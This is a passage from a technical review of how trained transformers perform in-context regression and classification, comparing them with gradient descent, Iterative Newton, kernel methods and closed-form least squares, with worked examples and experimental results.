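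Ding, Levinboim and colleagues (2023), in *CausalLM is not optimal for in-context learning*, explain the limits in the last row. They compare causal attention with prefix attention, which lets all the context examples use one another, and give both the weights of the construction. With prefix attention, the layers carry out ordinary gradient descent and converge to least squares. With causal attention, every position $j$ has its own implicit weight vector $w_j$, and with many layers these vectors satisfy

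$$w_{j+1}=w_j+\frac{y_{j+1}-w_j x_{j+1}}{\lVert x_{j+1}\rVert^2}\,x_{j+1}^{\top}.$$

This is online gradient descent, which goes through the examples once and takes a step on each. The step size here makes the new vector fit the newest example exactly, even if it then fits the earlier ones worse. In one dimension, the last example therefore determines the final weight. With the examples $(2,0)$ and $(1,1)$, the weight is 0 if $(2,0)$ comes last and 1 if $(1,1)$ does, while least squares gives 0.2.

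With more dimensions, each step corrects the weights only along the newest input. If the labels are noiseless and the inputs are spread evenly in all directions, each example removes on average $1/d$ of the remaining squared error. Forty examples in 16 dimensions would then leave about 8 per cent of the error, whereas least squares is exact after 16 examples. Ding and colleagues used these sizes in their simulations. With the mask, the error on queries stayed above 0.1 however many layers they applied, but without it the error kept falling. Even in the limit of many layers, the masked version needed more than 100 examples to reach an error below 0.01, and inputs with a non-zero mean slowed it further.

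These results are for weights fixed in advance, and training might produce weights that compensate for the mask. Ding and colleagues therefore trained 24-layer softmax transformers on the same kind of regression. When the layers had separate weights, the error was 0.0025 with prefix attention and 0.016 with causal attention. When all layers shared the same weights, the errors were 0.0086 and 0.19, respectively. The causal mask increased the error in both cases, but by much less when the layers had separate weights.

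The models of Garg and colleagues are evidence that trained causal transformers are not bound by the online limit. For regression in 20 dimensions, the online rule would leave 36 per cent of the error after 20 examples and 13 per cent after 40, whereas their transformer left 2 per cent and 0.06 per cent. To do regression this well, a causal transformer must use some algorithm other than the construction with a causal mask added.

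Ding and colleagues also pretrained versions of the language model T5 that differed only in the mask, then fine-tuned them on instructions. The largest prefix version answered 39.5 per cent of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, compared with 30.5 per cent for its causal counterpart. This benefit is large, but it doesn't show which algorithm either model uses, since many methods would work better if they could use all the examples when processing each one. Causal language models are also more sensitive than prefix models to the order of their examples, according to *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models* (2024).

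### Nonlinear functions of the input

Linear regression is too simple a task to account for in-context learning in general. Proposition 2 of von Oswald and colleagues extends the construction by using the feed-forward network, or MLP, that every standard transformer block contains. If the MLP replaces each input $x$ with features $m(x)$, the attention layer after it can take a gradient step on

$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert W\,m(x_i)-y_i\rVert^2 .$$

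The inner model is still linear in $W$, but its predictions can be nonlinear in $x$.

They tested this on sine waves $y=a\sin(\rho+x)$, with a new amplitude $a$ and phase $\rho$ for each prompt and 10 context examples. The transformer had a 40-dimensional embedding, an MLP with 160 hidden units and one linear attention layer. The control had the same embedding and MLP, but its last layer was an exact gradient step, and they trained the rest of the network with that step in place. Both models reached the same loss. Both models also made similar guesses before using the context and similar predictions afterwards.

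The task is less nonlinear than it looks. Since

$$a\sin(\rho+x)=(a\cos\rho)\,\sin x+(a\sin\rho)\,\cos x,$$

every wave is a linear combination of the same two features, $\sin x$ and $\cos x$. The MLP can learn these features once, during training, and leave only two coefficients for the context to determine. So the experiment supports gradient descent on top of fixed features, and it does not show that a transformer can learn new features from a prompt. The match with Proposition 2 is also loose in one respect, because the trained MLP transforms the labels along with the inputs.

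The attention scores themselves can also supply the non-linearity. Cheng, Chen and Sra (2023), in *Transformers Implement Functional Gradient Descent to Learn Non-Linear Functions In Context*, replace the dot product with a kernel $\mathcal K$, a similarity measure that equals a dot product between some set of features, possibly an infinite one. Their Proposition 1 proves that such a layer performs functional gradient descent, which updates a whole function $f$ rather than a weight vector:

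$$f_{\ell+1}(x)=f_\ell(x)+r_\ell\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i-f_\ell(x_i)\big)\,\mathcal K(x,x_i).$$

$r_\ell$ is the step size of layer $\ell$. When the kernel is the dot product, this is the original construction. Other kernels don't need an MLP, because the features are implicit in the attention scores.

The choice of kernel determines which functions the transformer learns well. Suppose the labels come from a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, with covariances given by a kernel. Cheng and colleagues prove that if the attention layers use the same kernel, the prediction approaches the best possible one as the number of layers grows.

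Softmax attention almost fits this scheme. Its numerator is the exponential kernel, $\exp(x^{\top}x'/\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls off, but softmax also divides by the total similarity $D(x)=\sum_j\mathcal K(x,x_j)$. Cheng and colleagues call the two algorithms very similar. The division does change the limit, though. If $\mathbf K$ is the matrix of similarities between the context inputs and $k(x)$ the vector of their similarities to the query, then summing the updates over infinitely many layers gives

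$$\frac{1}{D(x)}\,k(x)^{\top}\mathbf K^{-1}\big(D(x_1)\,y_1,\dots,D(x_n)\,y_n\big)^{\top},$$

provided that $\mathbf K$ has an inverse and the step size is small enough. The best prediction for matching Gaussian-process labels is $k(x)^{\top}\mathbf K^{-1}y$. The two agree when every point has the same total similarity to the context, which is a better approximation in long prompts than in short ones.

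The experiments fit this explanation. On labels from the exponential kernel, three-layer softmax transformers outperformed those with the exact kernel when the prompt had at least 6 examples. From five layers on, however, the exact kernel was best for prompts of 6 examples, and from six layers on, the gap was very small for prompts of 14. Cheng and colleagues conjecture that softmax needs fewer steps but uses the data less efficiently. Dividing by the total similarity also keeps the eigenvalues of the update matrix between 0 and 1, so a large step size is always safe. This may be why softmax makes faster progress in the first few layers.

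Their results on training generalise Theorems 3 and 4 of Ahn and colleagues. Like those theorems, they identify critical points of the outer loss that need not be global minima. The results cover softmax and ReLU, and training consistently reached weights of the predicted form in the experiments. With softmax or ReLU, however, these weights do not perform functional gradient descent exactly, because neither function is a kernel.

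### Classification by kernel gradient descent

More recently, researchers have looked for a learning problem in which softmax has a natural role, instead of treating it as a disturbance to a linear algorithm. Classification is a promising candidate because language models also output one of a discrete set of options. In *Softmax ≥ Linear*, Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) draw five random class vectors on a sphere for each prompt and label every input with the nearest one. The model receives 100 labelled inputs but not the class vectors.

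Their earlier result for attention with a kernel extends to softmax if all the inputs have length 1. On such inputs, the exponential kernel is proportional to the radial basis function, a standard kernel that depends only on distance. The softmax layer then takes one kernel gradient step on the cross-entropy loss with a learning rate proportional to

$$\frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\exp(x_i^{\top}x_{\text{query}}/\sigma^2)} .$$

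The rate is lower when many context inputs lie close to the query. Training sets two numbers, the kernel width $\sigma$ and an overall scale, whereas the linear layer has only a learning rate.

This quantity is a learning rate only in a loose sense. Gradient descent fits one model to the context, and that model can then give a prediction for any query. Here each query has its own step size, so no single gradient step produces all the predictions. Kernel smoothing describes the same outputs, as it does for any single gradient step from zero.

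A trained softmax layer closely matched the formula in its loss, its confidence and its sensitivity to the query. Dragutinović and colleagues then removed the two advantages of softmax, its learned width and its adaptive rate, one at a time. The adaptive rate helped little when the width was fixed at a poor value. With the best width but a constant rate, accuracy was almost as high as for full softmax, but the loss was worse because the model could not be more confident on easy prompts than on hard ones. So most of the gain over linear attention comes from learning the width, which sets how quickly similarity falls with distance.

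In some training runs, the layer learned to give most weight to the most distant examples and rule out their labels, instead of copying the labels of similar examples. Kernel gradient descent does not describe this "elimination" strategy, because under a kernel, two opposite points of equal length cannot be more similar to each other than each is to itself.

### Logistic regression by normalised gradient descent

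Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, found a loss for which softmax gives exactly the right weights. The labels are $+1$ or $-1$, and $z_i=y_ix_i$ is an input multiplied by its label. A weight vector $\theta$ classifies an example correctly when $\theta^{\top}z_i$ is positive. Their inner loss is the exponential loss, a close relative of the usual logistic loss:

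$$L(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\exp(-\theta^{\top}z_i).$$

Dividing its negative gradient by the loss gives

$$-\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{L(\theta)}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\exp(-\theta^{\top}z_i)}{\sum_k\exp(-\theta^{\top}z_k)}\,z_i .$$

The fraction is a softmax over the scores $-\theta^{\top}z_i$, so one attention head with these scores and the $z_i$ as values computes the sum. By Theorem 4.1, $L$ such layers perform exactly $L$ steps of normalised gradient descent, which here means that the gradient is divided by the current loss. The result holds for any context examples, and the construction needs one head per layer. According to Zhang and Cao, an earlier construction with ReLU attention needed on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ heads per layer to approximate a gradient step to within error $\epsilon$.

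For example, let $\theta=(1,0)$, $z_1=(1,0)$ and $z_2=(0,1)$. The scores are −1 and 0, so the softmax weights are 0.27 and 0.73. A step of size 1 moves $\theta$ to $(1.27,\,0.73)$. Most of the change comes from $z_2$, the example that the old vector did not yet classify. The step depends on the current model, so the objection that a single step from zero is only a weighted sum of labels does not apply here.

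The exactness depends on an unusual prompt format. The last token has a slot for $\theta$ itself, and the output is a weight vector rather than a query's label. The context tokens also contain the products $z_i$, although Zhang and Cao show that a small ReLU network can compute these from separate input and label entries if the inputs are bounded.

Theorem 4.5 covers training a single layer to imitate one step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\alpha$, starting from a random vector $\theta_0$ of length 1. It assumes that the inputs are Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ in each direction, the number of examples is at least of order $d^2$, all the layer's weights start at zero, and the step sizes and variance satisfy certain bounds. Under these conditions, only two numbers in the weight matrices ever change. One scales the values and converges to roughly $\alpha e^{\sigma^2/2}$,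 and the other scales the scores and converges to roughly 1. These are the weights of Theorem 4.1, up to a slight rescaling of the inputs.

Zhang and Cao emphasise that the layer learns normalised gradient descent although its training target is plain gradient descent, and suggest that transformers "may also discover algorithmic mechanisms" of their own. A simpler explanation is that softmax always divides by the sum of its exponentials, so this layer cannot leave the gradient unnormalised. In high dimensions, a random $\theta_0$ is nearly unrelated to the true classifier, so the inner loss at $\theta_0$ is close to $e^{\sigma^2/2}$ in every prompt, and the learned factor $\alpha e^{\sigma^2/2}$ cancels the division almost exactly. On the training data, the layer therefore matches its target about as closely as its architecture allows.

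The two algorithms behave differently when the layer runs repeatedly, because plain gradient steps shrink as the loss falls while normalised steps keep their size. With normalised steps, the direction of $\theta$ approaches the maximum-margin classifier, which leaves the widest gap between the classes, with an error of order $\log n/(\alpha L)$ after $L$ steps. Zhang and Cao give a far slower rate of $\log\log L/\log L$ for plain gradient descent. In their simulations with 500 examples in 20 and 30 dimensions, the repeated layer stayed very close to normalised gradient descent and beat plain gradient descent, including on input distributions absent from training.

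They also trained looped models from scratch, applying one layer 5, 10 or 20 times, with the true classifier as the target. Models with more steps reached a lower loss, and the weights of the 20-step model had the form in Theorem 4.1. This experiment is better evidence that training favours the algorithm, because the target no longer contained a gradient step, but their convergence theorem does not cover this case.

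## Gradient descent, Newton's method or neither: what deep trained transformers compute

A deep softmax transformer trained on regression prompts comes close to least squares, but we can't tell from its low error alone which procedure it uses. For any distribution of training prompts, the predictor with the lowest possible outer loss is the average of the possible answers, weighted by their probability given the context. When the weight vectors are Gaussian and the labels noiseless, this predictor is minimum-norm least squares. Every network that trains well ends up near it, regardless of which procedure its layers carry out.

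Evidence about the procedure has to come instead from models too small to reach the optimum, the contents of the middle layers, the rate at which predictions improve with depth, and prompts unlike those in training.

### Small models, narrow models and probes

Akyürek and colleagues trained softmax transformers on noiseless prompts of 40 examples in 8 dimensions and compared them with textbook methods in two ways. They computed the average squared difference between the transformer's predictions and the textbook method's. They also held the context fixed, recorded the transformer's answers to many new queries, fitted a linear function to those answers, and compared its weight vector with the textbook method's. On both measures, their best model, which has 16 layers, differs from least squares by less than 0.01 for almost any prompt length. One step of gradient descent, one pass of online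 gradient descent and nearest-neighbour averaging all match the model much less closely.

They then added noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to the labels and drew the weight vectors with variance $\tau^2$. The best predictor for this task is ridge regression with penalty $\lambda=\sigma^2/\tau^2$, and at every noise level the transformer matched ridge regression most closely at that penalty. This mainly shows that training brought the transformer close to the best predictor, because that predictor doesn't depend on the architecture or on how the model computes its predictions.

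The smaller models are more informative. With one layer, the closest match was a single gradient step, though the fit was still poor. Models with two to four layers came closest to ridge regression, even though these labels had no noise, and models with eight or more layers matched least squares. Akyürek and colleagues describe these as algorithmic phases. But they compared the models with one gradient step and not with several, so the middle phase could also be gradient descent with too few layers to converge. A few gradient steps recover most of the weights in directions where the inputs vary a lot and much less of them elsewhere, and a ridge penalty has the same effect.

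Width gives a clue of a different kind. Their ridge construction updates an inverse matrix with each new example through the Sherman–Morrison formula,

$$(A+xx^{\top})^{-1}=A^{-1}-\frac{A^{-1}xx^{\top}A^{-1}}{1+x^{\top}A^{-1}x},$$

so a token has to hold on the order of $d^2$ numbers. Trained models already behaved much like ridge regression with a width of 16 in 8 dimensions and 32 in 16 dimensions, where $d^2$ is 64 and 256. They can't be storing the whole inverse in one token, although they could spread it over many.

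Akyürek and colleagues froze a transformer trained on a 4-dimensional problem and trained small auxiliary networks, called probes, to recover two quantities from its hidden states. The moment vector $X^{\top}y$ became readable around layer 7, and the least-squares weight vector around layer 12. A probe with a hidden layer did better than a linear one, so the encoding differs from the one in their constructions. Probes recovered the moments much less well from a control transformer whose training prompts all had the same weight vector, so the original network does compute these quantities from the context. The order in which the two appear fits gradient descent, ridge regression and Newton's method, because all three need $X^{\top}y$ and end with the weight vector.

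### Iterative Newton

Iterative Newton finds a matrix inverse using only multiplication and subtraction. Let $S$ be the prompt's data matrix and $\beta=\frac1N\sum_i y_ix_i$, so that the least-squares weights are $S^{-1}\beta$. From a first guess $M_0$, the method repeats

$$M_{k+1}=2M_k-M_kSM_k$$

and takes $M_k\beta$ as its weights. The matrix $I-M_kS$ measures the remaining error, and substituting the update gives

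$$I-M_{k+1}S=(I-M_kS)^2 .$$

An error of 0.1 becomes 0.01, then 0.0001, then 0.00000001.

Gradient descent instead multiplies its error by the same matrix, $I-\eta S$, at every step. If Newton's method starts from $M_0=\eta I$, its error after $k$ iterations is $(I-\eta S)^{2^k}$, which is also the error of gradient descent after $2^k$ steps from zero. Newton's method therefore makes the same predictions that gradient descent makes after 1, 2, 4, 8, … steps, and skips the ones in between.

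The earlier prompt with inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,0.5)$ and labels 2 and 0.5 shows this. Its query is $(1,1)$, the correct answer is 3, and $\eta=1$.

| Newton iterations | Equivalent gradient steps | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.13 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.73 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.29 |
| 3 | 8 | 2.65 |
| 4 | 16 | 2.88 |
| 5 | 32 | 2.99 |

The advantage of Newton's method over gradient descent grows with the condition number $\kappa$. At $\kappa=100$, gradient descent with the best fixed learning rate needs 231 steps to reduce the worst error to 1 per cent and 691 steps to reduce it to one part in a million. Newton's method from the same start needs 8 iterations for the first target and 10 for the second. In general, Iterative Newton needs on the order of $\log\kappa+\log\log(1/\epsilon)$ steps, as does GD++.

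Because gradient descent and Newton's method follow nearly the same path, a close match with one is little evidence against the other. They differ in how far each step goes, so the useful measurement is how much progress each layer makes.

### How much one layer achieves

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) made this measurement in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*. They used the same kind of prompts and 12-layer model as Garg and colleagues. Because such a model produces a prediction only after its last layer, they froze the network and trained a new linear readout for each layer. This gave 12 successive predictions for every query.

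For each layer they then searched for the number of steps at which a known method behaves most similarly. They measured similarity as the cosine between the two methods' errors along a prompt, and separately as the cosine between the weight vectors that the predictions imply. Both measures gave the same trend. From layer 3 to layer 9, each layer adds about three iterations of Iterative Newton, and by the last few layers the model has essentially reached least squares. Gradient descent can match the later layers about as closely, but the number of steps that it needs grows exponentially with depth, and some individual layers do the work of hundreds of steps. This is what one would expect from the doubling in the table. (Their version of Newton's method starts from a multiple of $S$ instead of the identity, which changes the intermediate predictions but not the squaring of the error.)

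Their second test uses badly conditioned inputs. Half of the directions have variance 100 and the other half variance 1. The directions are random and change with each prompt, so no fixed preconditioner can correct for the unequal variances. The transformer still performed like 21 iterations of Newton's method, the same number as with equal variances. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps, too many for a 12-layer model to carry out separately.

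BFGS, which builds up its own estimate of the curvature, also advances in proportion to the transformer's layers, so Fu and colleagues claim only that transformers approximate "some second-order method". Conjugate gradient and a low-memory version of BFGS, which use less curvature information, converge more slowly than the transformer. LSTMs, an older recurrent architecture, don't improve from layer to layer and behave more like online gradient descent, predicting recent examples better than early ones.

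### Newton's method, GD++ or something faster

A transformer can certainly run Iterative Newton. In the construction by Fu and colleagues, each token holds an input $x_t$ next to the vector $M_kx_t$. Attention with $M_kx_j$ as both key and value, and $x_t$ as the query vector, computes

$$\sum_j (M_kx_j)(M_kx_j)^{\top}x_t=M_k\Big(\sum_j x_jx_j^{\top}\Big)M_kx_t ,$$

which is the term that the Newton update subtracts, up to a factor of $N$. No token ever stores a full matrix, so a width proportional to $d$ is enough. One layer performs one iteration, three layers at the start prepare $M_0$, and five at the end combine the result with the labels.

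The trained models don't seem to follow this construction. With eight layers of overhead, a 12-layer network would have room for only four iterations, but the trained one matches about 21. An even clearer difference is that the construction puts no information about the labels in the query's token until the final layers. A readout halfway through therefore couldn't predict well, yet readouts from the middle layers of the trained models do. This is closer to the stacked gradient steps of von Oswald and colleagues, where the query's label slot always holds the current prediction.

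GD++ also has this feature, and Vladymyrov and colleagues proved that it converges at a second-order rate. Fu and colleagues acknowledge the result in a footnote and count it in favour of their own claim. Little disagreement remains about speed, since plain gradient descent is too slow on either account. The remaining dispute is partly about the name, because GD++ can be called a variant of gradient descent or a second-order method, and partly about the mechanism. From layer to layer, GD++ makes the inputs better conditioned and reduces the context labels to residuals, while the Newton construction leaves the labels unchanged until the end. Researchers could in principle tell the two apart by examining hidden states, but not by measuring convergence rates. A retrained readout isn't ideal for this either, because it extracts the best linear prediction available at a layer, which later layers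 may not use.

Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2024) prove in *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* that two linear attention layers with two heads each can perform a Newton iteration on any matrix, and that one layer is enough for a symmetric matrix such as $S$. They also trained stacks of one to six linear attention layers on prompts of 50 examples in 10 dimensions. Each stack's outputs lay between those of Iterative Newton and a faster variant that cubes the error at each iteration, when both methods ran for as many iterations as the stack had layers.

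Their explanation is based on the highest power of the matrix to be inverted. A linear attention layer multiplies three quantities, so it can at most triple that power, which gives 9 after two layers. Newton's method reaches 7 after two iterations, and the cubing method reaches 17. A single linear attention layer can't match the three Newton iterations per layer in the GPT-2-style models, because they would raise the highest power at least eightfold. Softmax, LayerNorm and the feed-forward networks are not polynomials, so this limit doesn't apply to them, and they probably account for some of the speed.

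The linear stacks hardly improved beyond four layers, which Giannou and colleagues attribute to difficulties in training. They also varied one coordinate of the query while keeping the context fixed. Inside the training range, the outputs followed Newton's method. Outside it, they no longer followed the underlying linear function, whereas Newton's method would give a straight line everywhere. Part of this deviation may come from the training technique they took from von Oswald and colleagues, if that technique includes the limit on the size of token entries.

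### Precision and larger labels

An algorithm should also keep working when it runs for longer or receives larger numbers. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, by Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025), tests both. They trained softmax transformers with up to 64 layers on problems with 20 equations and 5 unknowns, so the answer is fully determined. At first the error fell faster with depth than that of gradient descent, which agrees with Fu and colleagues. It then stalled at a mean squared error of about $10^{-8}$, with little difference between 32 and 64 layers. Gradient descent in the same 32-bit arithmetic reaches about $10^{-14}$.

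The stall is compatible with an approximate second-order method. An error of $10^{-8}$ is so small that training does little to reduce it, and Fu and colleagues suggest the same explanation for the slow progress of their own last layers. The test with larger labels is harder to reconcile with such a method. When the labels were ten times as large, the error of a 12-layer transformer rose by a factor of $10^8$. The textbook methods keep the same relative error, so their squared error would rise by a factor of 100.

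To find the cause, Liu, Grogan and colleagues split gradient descent and Newton's method into three operations: copying between tokens, linear maps, and multiplying entries. Two-layer transformers learned the first two with errors of $10^{-8}$. For multiplication, even eight-layer transformers only reached errors of $10^{-6}$. The researchers prove that one single-head softmax attention layer cannot exactly square the entries of every input, and squaring is a special case of multiplication.

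They therefore turned to architectures made only of polynomials. One is linear attention. The other, BaseConv, applies two linear maps to the sequence $u$, mixes one of the results across positions by a convolution with learned filters $h$, and multiplies the two entry by entry:

$$\big[(uW_{\text{gate}}+b_{\text{gate}})\odot\big(h*(uW_{\text{in}}+b_{\text{in}})+b_{\text{conv}}\big)\big]W_{\text{out}}+b_{\text{out}} .$$

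Here $\odot$ is the entrywise product and $*$ is convolution. If both sides use the same map and the filter leaves its input unchanged, the layer squares its input. With weights set by hand, BaseConv runs gradient descent with an error of about $10^{-13}$, even at 100 layers.

Training did not find such weights. A BaseConv model trained end to end on least squares was no more precise than a transformer. Liu, Grogan and colleagues then trained three-layer models on the easier task of outputting the gradient. They found that random variation between batches obscured the training signal, so they adjusted the learning rate according to how well the gradients from different batches agreed, and averaged successive updates. With these changes, both architectures reached a precision of $10^{-13}$. Applying the learned gradient repeatedly in an outer loop solved least squares about 100,000 times more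 precisely than the best transformer. The same method could train a network to output the result of up to four gradient steps at once, but deeper networks were unstable without LayerNorm, which reduced precision by a factor of more than 1,000.

Matching the gradient very closely on the training distribution did not guarantee that a network had learned gradient descent. The linear attention model matched it there with a squared error of $10^{-13}$, yet on larger targets it did almost as badly as the transformer, and its repeated steps eventually diverged. BaseConv generalised far better. One possible reason is that three linear attention layers can produce terms of much higher degree than three BaseConv layers can. A stray high-degree term with a tiny coefficient has almost no effect at the training scale but grows quickly beyond it.

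### Bounded outputs

In *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025) extend the earlier test with enlarged coefficients from straight lines to polynomials of degree up to 6. For degree 1, the error is again close to zero at the training scale. The error rises to 2, 16 and 61 per cent of the error from always answering zero when the range of the coefficients is 2, 3 and 10 times as wide. The error curves for the higher degrees look much the same, although the regression problems differ in difficulty.

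Part of the failure arises because many transformers normalise the last hidden state before reading out the prediction. LayerNorm with scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ returns a vector no longer than $\lVert\gamma\rVert_\infty\sqrt d+\lVert\beta\rVert_2$, where $d$ is now the width of the network. The prediction therefore has a fixed bound, and the network cannot match a linear function whose values exceed it. The network might still compute the right answer internally and lose it at this last step. To test this, Naim and colleagues trained a model without the final normalisation, which removes the bound. It was excellent on familiar prompts, but its error still grew sharply with the coefficients. They attribute the rest of the failure to attention, which under a distribution shift can concentrate on a small part of the prompt and ignore the other examples.

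### Input directions absent from training

Hill and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models in 20 dimensions on prompts whose inputs all lay in a randomly chosen 10-dimensional subspace. The models did well on new prompts from that subspace, though their error levelled off orders of magnitude above that of least squares. They failed on prompts from the 10 remaining dimensions or from the whole space. Restricting the weight vectors instead of the inputs gave very similar results. Hill and colleagues conclude that least squares, gradient descent and similar rules cannot explain how these models generalise.

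That is right for the textbook versions, which treat all directions alike. It is less clear for gradient descent with a trained preconditioner. If a direction never occurs in training, the outer loss does not depend on what the preconditioner does there, so minimizing that loss does not push the corresponding entry toward its correct value.

Even a direction that does occur in training can cause trouble if its variance changes. In the prompt with inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,0.5)$, the preconditioner with diagonal entries 2 and 8 gives the exact answer in one step. Suppose training has fixed this matrix in the weights, and a new prompt has the inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ with labels 2 and 1. The hidden weights are still $(2,1)$, and the query $(1,1)$ still has the answer 3. The gradient step now gives

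$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&8\end{pmatrix}\cdot\frac12\left[2\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}+1\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\right]=\begin{pmatrix}2\\4\end{pmatrix},$$

and the prediction is 6. The entry 8 was right for an input of 0.5 and is four times too large for an input of 1. Five iterations of Newton's method from $M_0=I$ handle both prompts, with predictions of 2.99 and 3.00, because they work out the inverse from the inputs in the prompt.

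Different shifts therefore rule out different algorithms. In the following comparison, every method keeps settings that suit the training prompts.

| Method | Labels ten times larger | Inputs several times larger | Input directions absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, fixed learning rate | Same relative error | Diverges | Works |
| Gradient step with a trained preconditioner | Same relative error | Overshoots | Arbitrary step size |
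| Iterative Newton, fixed $M_0$ | Same relative error | Diverges | Works |
| Least squares | Same relative error | Works | Works |
| Trained softmax transformer | Relative error rises | Worse than least squares | Fails |

Larger inputs are a weak test, because several real algorithms also fail it. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* argues that transformers do something different from least squares, because least squares is robust to rescaled inputs. This is evidence against least squares but not against gradient descent. Larger labels are a much better test. Every method in the table passes it and the transformers do not, so none of these methods describes a trained softmax transformer on all prompts. At most, such a transformer approximates one of them within the range of its training data.

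Within and somewhat beyond that range, the resemblance can be detailed. Garg and colleagues trained their transformer on noiseless labels, then tested it on noisy ones. Least squares does worst on such prompts when the number of examples is close to the number of dimensions, because it can then fit the noise exactly, but only with very large weights. The transformer's error peaks at the same point, whereas ridge regression with a suitable penalty would avoid the peak. Sharing this failure with least squares is stronger evidence of a resemblance than sharing its successes. Hill and colleagues suggest that Garg and colleagues saw good generalisation because their shift was between the context examples and the query rather than between training and testing. This does not explain the results on noisy prompts, where the context labels themselves differ from those in training.

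Hill and colleagues also found that familiar prompts produce hidden states that vary mostly within a stable, low-dimensional space, with nearly the same two leading directions each time. Unfamiliar prompts produce more scattered states with unstable directions. A score for how closely the states match the familiar pattern correlates strongly with low error. A procedure that worked equally well for all inputs would be less likely to produce this difference, but the difference does not show which procedure the model uses on familiar prompts.

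### How the training tasks shape the procedure

Raventós and colleagues examined the number of tasks seen in training, in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023). Their training prompts use weight vectors from a fixed pool $w_1,\dots,w_T$, and they vary the size of the pool. With label noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the best predictor for such prompts is a weighted average of the pool,

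$$\hat w=\frac{\sum_t p_t\,w_t}{\sum_t p_t},\qquad p_t=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i(y_i-w_t^{\top}x_i)^2\Big),$$

which amounts to recognising a known task. If the pool contains only the slopes 1 and 3 and a new prompt follows $y=5x$, this predictor never answers more than $3x$, however many examples it receives. Ridge regression approaches $5x$.

When the pool of training tasks was small, the trained transformers behaved like the weighted average and could not solve new tasks. Above a certain number of tasks, they behaved like ridge regression, on new tasks as well. The title calls this non-Bayesian because the weighted average still predicts better on the training prompts, so the model is not optimal for its own training distribution. This is an exception to the rule that good training determines a model's predictions. It also shows that the same architecture can either recognize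 tasks it was trained on or learn new ones, depending on its training data.

The order and similarity of the examples matter too. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, study prompts in which neighbouring inputs resemble one another, as neighbouring words in a text do. For linear attention and a query unrelated to the context, they derive that $\ell$ correlated examples are worth only

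$$\ell_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1+\rho}{k_2+\rho}\,\ell$$

independent ones, where $\rho$ is the noise variance and $k_2$ measures the correlation, with $k_2=1$ for independent examples. If $k_2=3$ and there is no noise, 40 examples count as about 13. The formula holds for weak correlations and also approximates the results of more realistic transformers.

All the architectures improve when the query resembles the latest examples, but softmax attention gains far more than linear attention. Letey and colleagues suggest that softmax can give extra weight to the examples most informative about the current query, whereas linear attention compresses the context into summary statistics. This seems closer to kernel smoothing than to fitting one weight vector to the whole prompt. Most experiments on whether transformers perform gradient descent use independent examples, which do not favour this behaviour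 in softmax models.

### Least squares by division

Gradient descent and Iterative Newton both avoid division, which attention cannot do directly. LayerNorm can, since it divides by a standard deviation, and Akyürek and colleagues already used it this way in their ridge construction. Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, uses it to compute least squares without any iteration, for a line with one input variable. The prediction at a query $u$ is

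$$\hat y(u)=\bar y+\frac{C}{V}\,(u-\bar x),$$

where $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the averages of the inputs and labels, $V$ is the variance of the inputs, and $C$ is their covariance with the labels.

Two layers of linear attention with two heads and four numbers per token are enough. The first layer computes the averages and subtracts them from every token. The second computes $C$ and $V$ and writes $V$, $c$, $-c$ and $-V$ into the four slots, where $c$ is a very small multiple of $C$ times the centred input. These entries have mean zero and standard deviation almost exactly $V/\sqrt2$, so LayerNorm divides $c$ by $V$, up to a constant factor. The output layer then scales the result back up. The first version needs a long prompt because the query also enters the averages. A second paper, *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (Hagiwara, 2026),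 removes this condition by masking the query.

To test whether training finds this solution, Hagiwara trained the small network ten times on prompts of 50 examples, with the least-squares prediction as the target and a penalty that pushes unneeded output weights to zero. If LayerNorm performs the division, its scaling factor should vary with $1/V$ from prompt to prompt. The correlation between the two exceeded 0.9 in two of the ten runs. In the better of these, a regression on the network's outputs recovered the terms of the least-squares formula with coefficients of 1.000, 1.000 and −1.003.

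The coefficients are weak evidence, since any accurate predictor of least squares would produce them. The correlation is better evidence because it concerns an internal quantity, but it does not track accuracy closely. The fifth run had a correlation of 0.99 and a test error of 0.000109, while the tenth had a correlation of only 0.46 and a slightly lower error of 0.000090. Networks of the same size seem able to reach similar accuracy in more than one way. Four steps of gradient descent with a well-chosen learning rate also come close to the best run, with an error of 0.000061 against 0.000058. Hagiwara suggests that two layers are too few for that many steps, and that gradient descent may be effective in larger networks.

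## Next-token training and the claim that transformers become mesa-optimizers

Language models train on ordinary text, not on the labelled regression examples used in most earlier experiments. To narrow this gap, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues trained transformers on next-token prediction, although their tokens are vectors of numbers, not words (*Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, 2023). They conclude that training produces a mesa-optimizer, a trained model that itself runs an optimisation procedure when used.

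### Sequences from random dynamical systems

A linear dynamical system turns each state into the next one by multiplying it by a matrix:

$$s_{t+1}=W^{*}s_t+\text{noise}.$$

Here $W^{*}$ is a random orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length. Every sequence has its own $W^{*}$ and a random first state, so the transformer cannot store the matrix in its weights and has to infer it from the sequence.

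Any two neighbouring tokens can serve as a context example, with the first as the input and the second as the label. At position $t$ the inner loss is

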